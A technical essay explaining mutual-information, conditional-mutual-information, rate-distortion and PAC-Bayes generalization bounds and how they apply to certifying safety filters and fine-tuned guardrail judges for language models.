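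*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) explains why mutual information can be infinite. When the data distribution is continuous, even one data point contains infinite information, so an algorithm that reveals a single point has infinite mutual information with its training data. The paper notes that this happens even when the algorithm only outputs the average of normally distributed data.

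Text prompts and stored weights are discrete, so the information is finite for a real language model, but it can still be far too large to give a useful bound. A billion 16-bit weights could hold about 11 billion nats. With 1,000 training prompts, using that capacity as the limit on I(S;W) would give a bound of about 2,400 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. The actual information may be much smaller, but it is very hard to estimate. Random initial weights don't solve the problem either. When Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) randomised the seed for training an image classifier in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, the mutual information remained infinite.

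Xu and Raginsky suggest using a training algorithm that keeps the mutual information small, such as the Gibbs algorithm. It weights each model's starting probability by e^(−β × training loss), then picks a model at random from the resulting distribution. A larger β makes the choice depend more on the training data. For losses between 0 and 1, the mutual information is at most 2β nats, however many weights the model has. With β = 10 and 1,000 prompts, the bound on the average gap is 10 percentage points. A more specialised analysis of the same algorithm gives a bound of β/(2n), where n is the number of prompts. This is half a percentage point, so even a finite mutual-information bound can be 20 times looser than necessary.

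### The doubled sample

Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid infinite values by measuring something different. Instead of asking how much of the training set someone could reconstruct from the model, they ask how well someone could recognise the training prompts among others like them. Their construction has four steps:

1. Draw 2n i.i.d. prompts and arrange them in n pairs. Call the whole collection Z̃.
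2. Flip a fair coin for each pair to choose which prompt goes into the training set. The other prompt is known as a ghost. Let U be the list of n coin flips.
3. Train the model W on the n chosen prompts.
4. Show an observer all 2n prompts and the model, and measure how much the model reveals about the coin flips.

The result is the conditional mutual information, CMI = I(W; U | Z̃). Conditioning on Z̃ means the observer already knows the 2n prompts and is uncertain only about the flips. The ghost prompts are hypothetical, so a developer doesn't need to collect them for the theorem to hold.

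A coin flip contains one bit, so CMI can never exceed n bits, or n log 2 nats. It is zero if the model ignores its training data. If the model reveals exactly k of its training prompts and nothing about the others, CMI is k bits, no matter how long those prompts are. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2 CMI / n)

The proof follows the same two steps as before. It compares the real coin flips with fresh flips that are independent of the model. Under fresh flips, each pair contributes the difference between its two losses with a random sign, so its expected value is zero. The difference ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single loss, so σ is 1 instead of 1/2.

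Suppose CMI is 0.01 nats per training prompt, or 10 nats (about 14 bits) for 1,000 prompts. The bound is then √0.02 ≈ 0.14, so the average gap is at most about 14 percentage points. At the maximum CMI of log 2 per prompt, the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when CMI is less than half a nat per prompt.

Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove a sharper bound for models that never fail on their training prompts. In that case the expected failure rate on new prompts is at most CMI/(n log 2), which is the CMI per prompt in bits.

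| CMI per prompt (nats) | Limit on the average gap | Limit on the expected failure rate if the model never fails in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.693 (the ceiling) | Vacuous | Vacuous |
| 0.1 | 45% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.0001 | 1.4% | 0.014% |

The new definition gives a finite bound for the safety filter with the unrounded cutoff, where the mutual information was infinite. Given the 2,000 candidate prompts, the cutoff is the lowest score with probability 1/2, the second lowest with probability about 1/4, and so on. Steinke and Zakynthinou use this pattern to show that the CMI for learning a threshold is at most 2 bits. The general bound then limits the average gap to 5.3%, and the sharper one limits the expected failure rate to 0.2%, about twice the true value of 0.1%.

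That calculation was easy because the model was a single number. For more complicated models, Steinke and Zakynthinou give ways to limit CMI without measuring it. One is differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. This limits CMI to ε²n/2, so the average gap is at most ε. A developer who trained with ε = 0.1 would know in advance that the average gap could not exceed 10 points.

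### Membership inference

CMI is closely related to membership inference, a privacy attack in which someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. The observer in the doubled sample has the same task, except that the candidates come in pairs.

Suppose the loss is 0-1 and an attacker sees both prompts in a pair. If the model fails on only one of them, the attacker guesses that this one is the ghost. If the model passes both or fails both, the attacker guesses at random. When the average generalization gap is g, the guess is correct with probability 1/2 + g/2, so a gap of 14 points would give an accuracy of 57%. If the mutual information is 0.01 nats per prompt, no attacker can average more than about 57%, so the gap cannot be much above 14 points.

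*Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues, 2020) gives an inequality relating CMI to the chance that an attacker recovers every coin flip correctly. With 1,000 prompts and 10 nats of CMI, it implies that the attacker gets at least one flip wrong more than 98% of the time.

The reverse does not hold, because a model can reveal a great deal about its training set and still have a small gap. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that a neural network may store information in weights that have no effect on its predictions. Language models also need to memorise facts that follow from no general rule. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, study a simplified world in which true facts are random and rare. If a model recognises every true fact but its confidence scores hold only R nats per fact, it must also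 accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones, which is about 37% at one nat per fact. They also stress that low information limits only the gap, not the failure rate. For example, a model that gives the same harmful answer to every prompt reveals nothing about its training set and has no gap, because it fails on seen and unseen prompts alike.

### Computing the information from losses

The gap depends on a model only through its losses. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore define evaluated CMI, which measures how much information the losses on all 2n prompts contain about the coin flips. Computing losses from the model cannot add information about the flips, so evaluated CMI is never larger than ordinary CMI. A language model might memorise thousands of facts from its training prompts and still have a low evaluated CMI, as long as the grader's pass/fail labels are much the same on training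 prompts and ghosts.

Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, go further and treat each pair separately. If L_i is the pair of losses on the two prompts in pair i, their bound is

|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n) × Σ √(2 I(L_i; U_i | Z̃))

With pass/fail labels, each pair has only four possible results, so the information is much easier to estimate than it is for billions of weights. However, evaluated CMI gives a bound only for the grader that produced the losses, while ordinary CMI gives one for every possible grader at once. A developer who changes the definition of misbehaviour has to recalculate the evaluated CMI.

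Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a similar bound that uses predictions instead of losses. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 20,000 images. Its error rate was 5 points higher on new images than on its training images, and the bound on this gap was 16 points. They also tried a noisy training method that allowed comparison with a bound based on weights. After one pass through the data, the gap was about 2 points, the prediction-based bound about 10 and the weight-based bound about 45. These are respectable results for deterministic or nearly deterministic training, where many earlier bounds were useless. But estimating the information requires training the model repeatedly with new coin flips, which is practical for an image classifier but hardly practical for a large language model.

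Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, reduce each pair to the difference between its two losses. For a 0-1 loss and a model that never fails on its training prompts, they show that the failure rate on new prompts exactly equals the average information, in bits, that these differences give about the coin flips. If the model fails on one prompt in a pair, that prompt must be the ghost, so the difference determines the coin flip and gives one bit. If the model passes both, the difference gives no information about the flip. If a model fails on 2% of ghosts, the differences therefore give an average of 0.02 bits per pair.

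The method is of limited practical use because, to measure the information in these loss differences, a developer has to know how often the model fails on prompts outside its training set. Anyone with enough such prompts could calculate a split-sample bound instead. Even the loss differences can contain too much information for the bound to be useful. In *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel (2026) proves that for one class of problems, every sufficiently accurate learning method has some distribution on which such bounds stay above a constant while the true gap shrinks towards zero.

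### One model or the average model

The bounds so far limit the average gap over many training runs, but a developer usually releases a model from one run. Steinke and Zakynthinou give an example in which an algorithm outputs a fixed, harmless model in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, it outputs a model that has memorised its training set and fails on every new prompt. The average gap is one percentage point. CMI is about 0.01 bits per prompt, which gives a correct bound of about 12 points on that average. A developer who releases the model from a single run still has a 1% chance of releasing the one that fails.

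It is possible to convert these averages into statements about single runs, but the price is high. From their bound on the average squared gap, Steinke and Zakynthinou derive

P(|L(W) − L_S(W)| ≥ ε) ≤ (3 CMI + log 3) / (nε²)

With 1,000 prompts and 10 nats of CMI, the average gap is at most 14 points. But with 95% confidence, this formula can only limit the gap to 79 points.

Xu and Raginsky have a tail version with a similar weakness. To keep the probability of a gap larger than α below β, it requires

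n = (8σ²/α²) × (I(S;W)/β + log(2/β))

If the model is independent of the prompts, only the logarithmic term remains, so raising the confidence level changes the bound little. Otherwise, cutting β by a factor of ten makes the information term ten times as large.

Better guarantees require measuring information for the particular run instead of averaging it over runs. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, describe PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind, in which the term for the confidence level grows only with log(1/β). Most of these bounds hold with high probability over the training set but still average over any randomness in the algorithm. A guarantee about the one model the developer releases requires a "single-draw" bound. Hellström and Durisi also derive high-probability versions of their evaluated CMI bounds.

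For a fresh held-out set, the mutual-information bound correctly gives an average gap of zero, but it does not cover the sampling error in a single score, which still requires a split-sample bound.

### Both sets must come from one distribution

All of these theorems assume that seen and unseen prompts come from the same distribution, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues explicitly restrict their work to this case. The proofs depend on this assumption. In Xu and Raginsky's version, it makes the gap average zero when the model and the prompts are independent. In the doubled sample, it makes the two prompts in a pair interchangeable, so only a coin flip determines which is the ghost. If the training prompts came from P_eval and the ghosts from P_deploy, an observer might tell them apart by reading them, and swapping them in the proof would no longer be valid.

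Lowering the mutual information does not fix this. In Kaur's example, the mutual information between the model and fresh test prompts is already zero, yet the model passes its test and fails nearly every user.

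## What does rate-distortion theory add?

Mutual-information bounds can fail when a model contains fine detail about its training data, even if that detail hardly affects its behaviour. In the safety filter example, a cutoff with endless digits gave an infinite bound. Rounding the cutoff gave a finite bound, but only for the rounded filter. Rate-distortion theory lets the developer release the exact filter and use the rounded one only in the proof.

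### Lossy compression

Rate-distortion theory began with Claude Shannon's work in 1948 on how many bits a message needs. Recording 1,000 tosses of a fair coin exactly takes 1,000 bits. If about 11% of the recorded results may be wrong, we can save space by skipping 22% of the tosses and guessing them, since about half the guesses will be right. That takes 780 bits, but the best codes for long sequences need only about half a bit per toss, or 500 bits here. Such a code uses a list of about 2^500 sequences, chosen so that almost any run of tosses matches some entry in about 89% of places. The record is the position of the closest entry on the list.

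The savings are greater for continuous quantities. Specifying an exact number between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many bits, but one bit is enough to specify which half it is in. Guessing the middle of that half is then never wrong by more than 0.25.

The rate-distortion function gives the best possible trade-off. Let W be the original quantity, Ŵ its approximation, and ϱ(W, Ŵ) the error, or distortion. For a tolerated average error ε,

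RD(ε) = the smallest I(W; Ŵ) for which E[ϱ(W, Ŵ)] ≤ ε

The minimum is over every way of producing Ŵ from W, including random ones. For the fair coin, it is one bit per toss at ε = 0, half a bit at ε = 0.11 and zero bits at ε = 0.5, where guessing is good enough.

### A coarser model in the proof

Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, apply this idea to trained models. W is now the model, S is its training set of n prompts, and Ŵ is a coarser model. The distortion is the difference between their generalization gaps. Writing gap(S, W) for L(W) − L_S(W), they define

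R(ε) = the smallest I(S; Ŵ) for which |E[gap(S, W) − gap(S, Ŵ)]| ≤ ε

and prove that, for a σ-sub-Gaussian loss and any ε,

|E[gap(S, W)]| ≤ √(2σ² R(ε) / n) + ε

In the proof, Xu and Raginsky's bound limits the coarser model's average gap to the square root, and the original model's average gap differs from the coarser model's by at most ε. Setting ε to zero and using the original model as Ŵ gives back the Xu-Raginsky bound. The coarser model doesn't have to perform well, since only its gap matters. It could fail on every prompt, seen and unseen, which would make its gap zero.

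In the filter example, the developer sets the cutoff at the lowest score among 1,000 harmful training prompts. If the scores of harmful prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding the cutoff down to one of 1,024 levels changes the failure rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The filter blocks every training prompt with or without rounding, so the gap changes by the same amount. The table gives the resulting bound for several degrees of rounding.

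| Bits for the coarser cutoff | Square-root term | Largest possible ε | Bound on the exact filter's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.4% | 0.002% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 | 5.3% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Eight bits is the best choice in the table. The last row looks useless only because its estimate of ε is so crude. With no bits available, the coarser cutoff is always zero, so the filter blocks everything and has no gap. The true ε is then the exact filter's own average gap, about 0.1%, and using it would make the bound exact, but the developer would already have to know the gap to do so. A rate-distortion bound is informative only when someone can limit ε without first working out the gap.

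### The average of normally distributed data

Sefidgaran and colleagues' main example shows both the method's strength and this difficulty. Each data point is a list of d independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ₀². The "model" W is the average of n data points, so each of its coordinates is normal with variance σ₀²/n. I(S; W) is infinite, as it is for the unrounded cutoff.

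To get a finite bound, they measure distortion by the squared distance between two models and assume that it limits the change in loss:

|ℓ(z, w) − ℓ(z, ŵ)| ≤ 𝔏 ‖w − ŵ‖²

Replacing w by ŵ changes the loss on new data by at most this amount and the training loss by at most this amount, so the gap changes by at most twice as much. The rate-distortion function of a normal distribution has a known formula. For a total squared error of D, it is (d/2) log(dσ₀²/(nD)) nats, so cutting the error to a quarter costs one more bit per coordinate. Substituting D = ε/(2𝔏) gives

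|E[gap(S, W)]| ≤ √(σ² d log(2𝔏dσ₀²/(nε)) / n) + ε

At ε = 2𝔏dσ₀²/n, the logarithm is log 1 = 0, so the square root is zero and the bound is 2𝔏dσ₀²/n. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n even though the mutual information is infinite. The rate is zero, and the coarser model is a list of zeros whatever the data, because the average is already so close to zero that a more precise description would not justify the extra bits.

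However, taken literally, the assumption about the loss holds only if the loss does not depend on the model, and the average gap is then zero anyway. If we move from any model to any other in N equal steps, each step changes the loss by at most 𝔏 times the squared distance between the two models divided by N², so the total change is at most 𝔏 times that squared distance divided by N. Since N can be as large as we like, the two models must have the same loss.

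The 1/n rate is still correct when the loss is the squared distance from a data point to the model. This loss averages dσ₀²(1 + 1/n) on a new point and dσ₀²(1 − 1/n) on a training point, so the gap is exactly 2dσ₀²/n. Under the more usual assumption that the loss changes by at most 𝔏 times the unsquared distance, the zero-rate argument gives 2𝔏σ₀√(d/n), which is also finite but shrinks only as 1/√n.

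### A bound for a single training run

Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a tail bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a single run:

gap(S, W) ≤ √(2σ² (R + log(1/δ)) / n) + ε

Here R comes from a stricter definition of compressibility, which involves m independent training runs, each with its own training set. Before any run starts, someone lists at most e^(mR) blocks of m coarser models each. A block is suitable if its average gap is no more than ε below the smallest gap in the m real runs. The probability that the list has no suitable block must fall at least as fast as δ^m as m grows.

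If one run has a gap of at least Δ with probability p, then all m runs do with probability p^m. When they all do, any suitable block has an average gap of at least Δ − ε. A particular block on the list has an average gap this large with probability at most e^(−mn(Δ−ε)²/2σ²), by the same reasoning as for Hoeffding's bound. Multiplying by the number of blocks gives e^(m(R − n(Δ−ε)²/2σ²)). Setting this equal to δ^m and solving for Δ gives the tail bound.

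Every learning algorithm satisfies the definition for some R. Sefidgaran and colleagues show that R can be set to the highest rate needed across all joint distributions of training sets and models whose KL divergence from the real one is at most log(1/δ). In effect, the algorithm must stay compressible at rate R even when moderately unlucky runs become typical.

This helps in Steinke and Zakynthinou's example, where 1% of runs output a model that has memorised its training set and the rest output a fixed, harmless one. At 95% confidence, the bound covers distributions within a KL divergence of log 20 (3.0 nats) of the real one. A distribution containing only the bad runs is log 100 (4.6 nats) away, so it is excluded. Every permitted distribution therefore includes some harmless runs, so the fixed harmless model is a good enough coarser model and the rate is zero. With 1,000 prompts, the tail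 bound is 3.9 percentage points, whereas Steinke and Zakynthinou's own formula for single runs gives about 66. At 99.5% confidence, the distribution of bad runs is included and the rate becomes very large, as it should, because the gap is 100 points in 1% of runs.

### The dispute over convex problems

Much of the interest in information-theoretic bounds came from trying to explain why large models often work well on new data despite having far more parameters than training examples. Two results cast doubt, even for simple problems, on the hope that such models contain little information about their training examples.

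Both results concern stochastic convex optimization, in which each data point defines a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function and the learner looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Standard methods can get within ε of that loss with about 1/ε² examples, however many parameters the model has.

Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, studies a problem where the loss is the squared distance between a model and data points with d coordinates, each equal to plus or minus 1/√d. The best model is the mean of the distribution. Livni proves that any accurate learner with few examples must, on some such distribution, retain information about its training set that grows with d. For a learner that fits m examples almost as well as possible, the Xu-Raginsky bound is at least about √d/m. With 1,000 examples and a million parameters, this is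 about 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, though the learner's true excess loss is only about 0.001. Learning the mean requires a little information about every coordinate, which adds up to a lot of information but raises the loss on new data only slightly.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) shows that CMI, the measure based on the doubled sample, has a similar problem, even though no example can contribute more than one bit to it. For every learner that gets within ε of the best loss, there is a distribution on which its CMI is at least of order 1/ε². An efficient learner needs roughly that many examples, so it reveals a constant amount of information per example, and the CMI bound doesn't shrink as the training set grows. Measuring the information from each example separately doesn't fix this.

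Attias and colleagues also construct an attacker that can identify a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely mistaking a fresh example for one of them. They conclude that memorisation is necessary in these problems. Their construction needs at least on the order of n² log n parameters for n training examples, which is about 7 million when n is 1,000.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that the problem lies in describing the model exactly. Their bound uses a coarser model built in four steps:

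1. Draw a random matrix Θ without looking at the data.
2. Use it to project the model from its D dimensions down to a much smaller number.
3. Add noise to the projection, or round it, to limit how much information it can contain.
4. Use Θ to map the result back to D dimensions, and compare its average gap with the original model's.

The resulting bound adds a CMI term for the compressed model to the difference ε between the two average gaps. For the counterexample with a linear loss, projecting the model onto one dimension is enough to give a bound of 8LR/√n, where L limits how fast the loss can change and R limits the length of the model vector. This bound holds for every learning algorithm, every data distribution and any number of parameters. The projection distorts individual models badly, but the errors largely cancel in the average gap. The same bound covers Livni's example, because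 the extra terms in a squared distance do not affect the gap.

This shows that the counterexamples apply only to information-theoretic bounds that describe the model exactly. It is less convincing as an explanation of why these learners generalize. With a linear loss −L⟨w, z⟩ and data vectors no longer than 1, the gap is L times the inner product of the model with the error in the sample mean. The model's length is at most R and the average length of that error is at most 1/√n, so the average gap is at most LR/√n. This elementary argument uses no information theory, yet its bound is eight times smaller (0.03 instead of 0.25 with L = R = 1 and 1,000 examples). Livni had made a similar point, that standard tools already explain why the problem is easy.

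The two sides' results on memorisation can also both be true, although their conclusions seem to conflict. The 2025 paper shows that every learning algorithm for the linear problem has a compressed counterpart with almost the same average gap, and that no attacker can reliably trace a substantial share of the training set from this counterpart. But the counterpart's vectors can be enormously long, and the theorem of Attias and colleagues covers only models of limited length.

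For a wider family of problems that need not be convex, the 2025 bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times at the usual 1/√n rate. Extending the bound to more general learning problems remains an open problem, and the dispute does not settle what happens in a large language model.

### Language data and small samples

The theorems so far assume i.i.d. examples, which the successive tokens (words or word pieces) of a text clearly are not. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, replace this assumption with a weaker one. Their training set has N independent sequences of T tokens. Within a sequence, each token may depend on the previous ρ tokens but on nothing earlier. They also assume that the model's parameters are bounded and that its raw scores for each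 token lie between −B and B. For a vocabulary of d tokens, the average gap in prediction loss is at most

(2B(1 + 2ρ) + log d) × √(τ R(ε) / (2NT)) + ε

Here τ measures how slowly the influence of earlier tokens in a sequence fades, and it is at least 4. The factor in front is large because changing one token can affect up to ρ later predictions.

With scores limited to 10, a context of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 8,000, that factor is about 5,150. Even with τ at its minimum and ε at zero, the rate must be less than one nat per 53 million training tokens to keep the bound below one nat per token. Kavian and colleagues' refined version omits the factor of 1 + 2ρ but uses the forgetting time of the whole context window, which is at least 128 steps for a window of 128 tokens. The permitted rate is therefore still at most about one nat per 215,000 tokens.

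Kavian and colleagues also work out how the bound grows with context length for a simplified transformer with a single attention layer, and compare the trend with experiments. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, lengthening the context from 2 to 128 tokens lowered training loss more than test loss, so the gap between them widened. On a series of temperature readings from an electrical transformer, the gap grew from about 0.07 to about 0.17 as the context lengthened, and test loss stopped improving at around 32 readings. Kavian and colleagues say these experiments check the direction of the effect, not the numerical bounds. The theory is also about prediction loss, and a model that predicts text well may still give harmful answers.

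In *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) treat the training set, rather than the model, as the compressed message. Choosing examples is the encoding step, and training is the decoding step, which is meant to recover the true relationship between inputs and answers. This lets them use results on compressing short messages, where chance matters more than in the long messages Shannon studied. For a given training algorithm, they derive lower bounds on the error and on the number of examples needed. These bounds hold even for the best possible choice of examples, and they separate the effect of overfitting from that of using an algorithm that doesn't suit the task.

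These bounds are lower bounds on error, so they can show that a training set is too small but never that a model is safe. They also assume, among other things, that error is bounded and that the sampling strategy is optimal and can pick any example it needs from the regions it can reach. For a finite sample, Sugiyama and Uchida measure error only on the regions from which the training examples came. They treat other regions as outside the distribution, although a deployed model could fail there.

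### A finished model and fresh prompts

In a held-out evaluation, the model is complete before anyone draws the test prompts. Let S now be the test set instead of the training set. The best "coarser" model is then the model itself. It is the same whichever prompts the developer draws, so it contains no information about them, and both R and ε are zero. This remains true under all the nearby distributions in the tail bound, because each of them must give the same model. For a pass/fail score, σ is 1/2, and the bound becomes

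gap(S, W) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

This is exactly Hoeffding's bound, so rate-distortion theory adds nothing for a fixed model and fresh prompts. Finding a better coarser model cannot tighten the bound, because the rate is already zero and the remaining term comes from sampling error. When the evaluation finds no failures, the exact binomial limit is much tighter than Hoeffding's bound.

The rate measures only information about the prompts in S, so evidence that a model is compressible does not tighten a bound from fresh held-out prompts. For example, showing that a model behaves almost identically when each weight is stored in 4 bits instead of 16 might tighten a bound based on the training prompts, but the bound from 1,000 fresh prompts stays the same.

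The theory can help when the data also shaped the model, as with training prompts, leaked test prompts and prompts that the developer used to choose between models. Even then, setting some data aside may work better. In the filter example, the best bound in the table was 5.7%, and it limited only the average gap. The developer could instead set the cutoff with 500 of the prompts and test it on the other 500. Half the time, no test prompt would get through, and the exact 95% limit would then be 0.6%.

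The quantity ε measures the difference between two models on the same distribution, so it doesn't allow for differences between the evaluation and deployment distributions.

### What cannot be computed for a large model

If the data did influence the model, the developer still needs values for the formula, some of which are easy to get while others can't be obtained.

| Quantity | Can a developer obtain it for a large language model? |
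|---|---|
| n, δ and σ | Yes. The developer knows n, chooses δ, and can use σ = 1/2 for a pass/fail score. |
| The rate R(ε) | No. It depends on how the model would vary across all possible training sets. |
| The highest rate over nearby distributions | No. It requires solving the same problem for every distribution close to an unknown one. |
| The difference in gaps, ε | Only with fresh prompts, or with a proven limit on how much compression can change the gap. |
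| The forgetting time τ of real text | No. Real text may not have a fixed, finite memory at all. |

Sefidgaran and colleagues call R(ε) "in general intractable". If small changes to the model have a limited effect on the loss, a simpler bound requires only the distribution of trained models, not how they relate to their training sets. Standard algorithms can compute this bound when there are few possible models, but for a large model, even estimating the distribution would mean repeating the training many times. The condition on the loss also may not hold for pass/fail labels, because if the model answers deterministically, a tiny change in its weights can turn a pass into a failure.

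Researchers have made more progress with small networks. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) evaluates rate-distortion bounds for networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks are trained in or near a random low-dimensional subspace, which makes them easier to compress. The paper describes earlier information-theoretic bounds for neural networks as "fundamentally intractable and pessimistic", with no practical use beyond very small examples.

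Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, object that a developer with only one training set cannot compute a bound that depends on the unknown joint distribution of data and models. They derive bounds in which the rate can vary with the training set and model. To test one of these bounds, they trained two image classifiers and measured how compressible the weights were over ten further passes through the data. The larger network had 6.3 million weights, too many to analyse together, so they sampled connections from each layer and scaled up the results. The estimated bound followed the true generalization gap as they changed the learning rate, and the network with the smaller gap was more compressible. This suggests that compressibility is a useful indicator of generalization, but an estimate scaled up from a sample of connections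 is not a proven upper limit on the gap.

Data-dependent PAC-Bayes-type bounds do not require knowing the joint distribution. Sefidgaran and Zaidi note that a few researchers have computed these bounds for neural networks by first compressing or pruning the network. A developer can measure the size of a compressed model directly, without retraining it.

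## Has a compression bound certified a real safety model?

Yes, but the model was a judge, not a chatbot. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned guardrail models, which read a prompt, a response or both and label them safe or unsafe. They calculated an upper limit on each judge's error rate from the labelled examples used to fine-tune it, without held-out data. Their tightest limit was 16.9%, for a judge that got 16.2% of its test examples wrong.

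### The PAC-Bayes bound

When a developer trains a judge on n labelled examples, Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply to the judge's error rate on those examples. The developer used them to choose the judge, and among enough candidates, some will do well on them by luck.

One solution is a bound that holds for every possible judge at once. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each possible judge h a prior weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The developer then applies Hoeffding's bound to each judge with δ × P(h) in place of δ. The probability that the bound fails for any judge is at most the sum of these values, which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every judge therefore satisfies

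R(h) ≤ R_train(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where R(h) is the judge's error rate on the whole distribution and R_train(h) is its error rate on the training examples. The developer can now pick a judge in any way, including by training on the same examples and comparing many versions. The cost of this freedom is the term ln(1/P(h)), which is small only for judges that had a large weight from the start.

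PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a model drawn at random from some distribution Q, at a cost of KL(Q‖P). If Q always produces the same judge, the cost is again ln(1/P(h)). Lamb and colleagues use this simple case because safety teams normally deploy one fixed judge. Their published figures come from a tighter bound, equivalent to

KL(R_train(h) ‖ R(h)) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n

The left-hand side is the divergence between two coin flips with those error probabilities. The same divergence appears in the proof of Hoeffding's bound. In the experiments, the simpler square-root bounds were about 1.5 percentage points looser on average.

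### From 576 bits to 80

The prior gives more weight to judges with shorter descriptions. A judge that takes b bits to write down has weight 2^(−b), so each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to ln(1/weight). By Kraft's inequality, the weights add up to at most 1 as long as no judge's code is the beginning of another's.

The compressed description only has to include the fine-tuning. The original guardrail model may have 8 billion parameters, but it adds nothing to the description's length if it was complete before the developer drew the examples and does not depend on them. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the original models' training data. All four benchmarks are public, so the assumption that the models do not depend on them deserves more checking.

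A common way to fine-tune cheaply is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix. Even this adaptor takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark, which is too many for a useful bound from 300,000 examples. Lamb and colleagues therefore turn to a much smaller variant called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W₀ to

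W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from a standard factorization of W₀, and a random seed determines the matrices P₁ to P_u. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which all the weight matrices in a layer can share. With u = 1, the whole adaptor for Llama Guard 3 8B, which has 32 layers, is 32 numbers.

Quantization then rounds each number to one of a few values. With 2 bits per number, the values are −s, 0 and s, where s is a scale stored in 16 bits. The 32 numbers take 64 bits, and a separate scale for each layer adds 512, for a total of 576. The new method, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, which cuts the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

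Rounding this coarsely can make the judge less accurate. If s is large enough to avoid cutting off the largest number, any number less than a third as large rounds to zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore try smaller values of s, which preserve more of the small numbers but cut off a few of the largest. At 2 bits, this reduced the average rise in training error from 12.5 percentage points to 6.5.

### What 80 bits cost

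A decoder also has to know where the code ends, so the developer writes its length first, using a standard code for whole numbers called the Elias delta code. For an 80-bit adaptor, this adds 11 bits. The total is 91 bits, or 63 nats. (The real files are slightly longer, because they also record the random seed and the chosen settings.)

With 10,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the slack in the simplified bound is √((63 + 3)/20,000), or about 0.06. The table compares this with other adaptors and with Hoeffding's bound on a held-out set of the same size.

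| What the developer must describe | Cost in nats | Slack with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh held-out set) | 0 | 1.2 points |
| 80-bit adaptor | 63 | 5.7 points |
| 576-bit adaptor | 410 | 14.4 points |
| 800,000-bit LoRA adaptor | About 555,000 | Vacuous |

Describing the 80-bit adaptor raises the bound's numerator from 3 nats to 66, so 10,000 training examples give the same slack as about 450 held-out ones.

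### Certified and measured error

Lamb and colleagues tested five guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on four benchmarks. Egida contains jailbreak attempts with responses from ten open-weight models. OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts. In Aegis 2.0, the guardrail assesses both prompts and responses, and in BeaverTails it assesses responses to user questions. The table gives the range across the five models, and all limits are at 95% confidence.

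| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT certified limit | Ordinary LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 14.0–14.6% |

The certificates on BeaverTails are tight, averaging about 1 point above the measured error. On Egida the average gap is about 20 points. An error limit of 36% to 40% shows that a judge does better than random guessing, but a safety team would be unlikely to deploy a judge on that basis.

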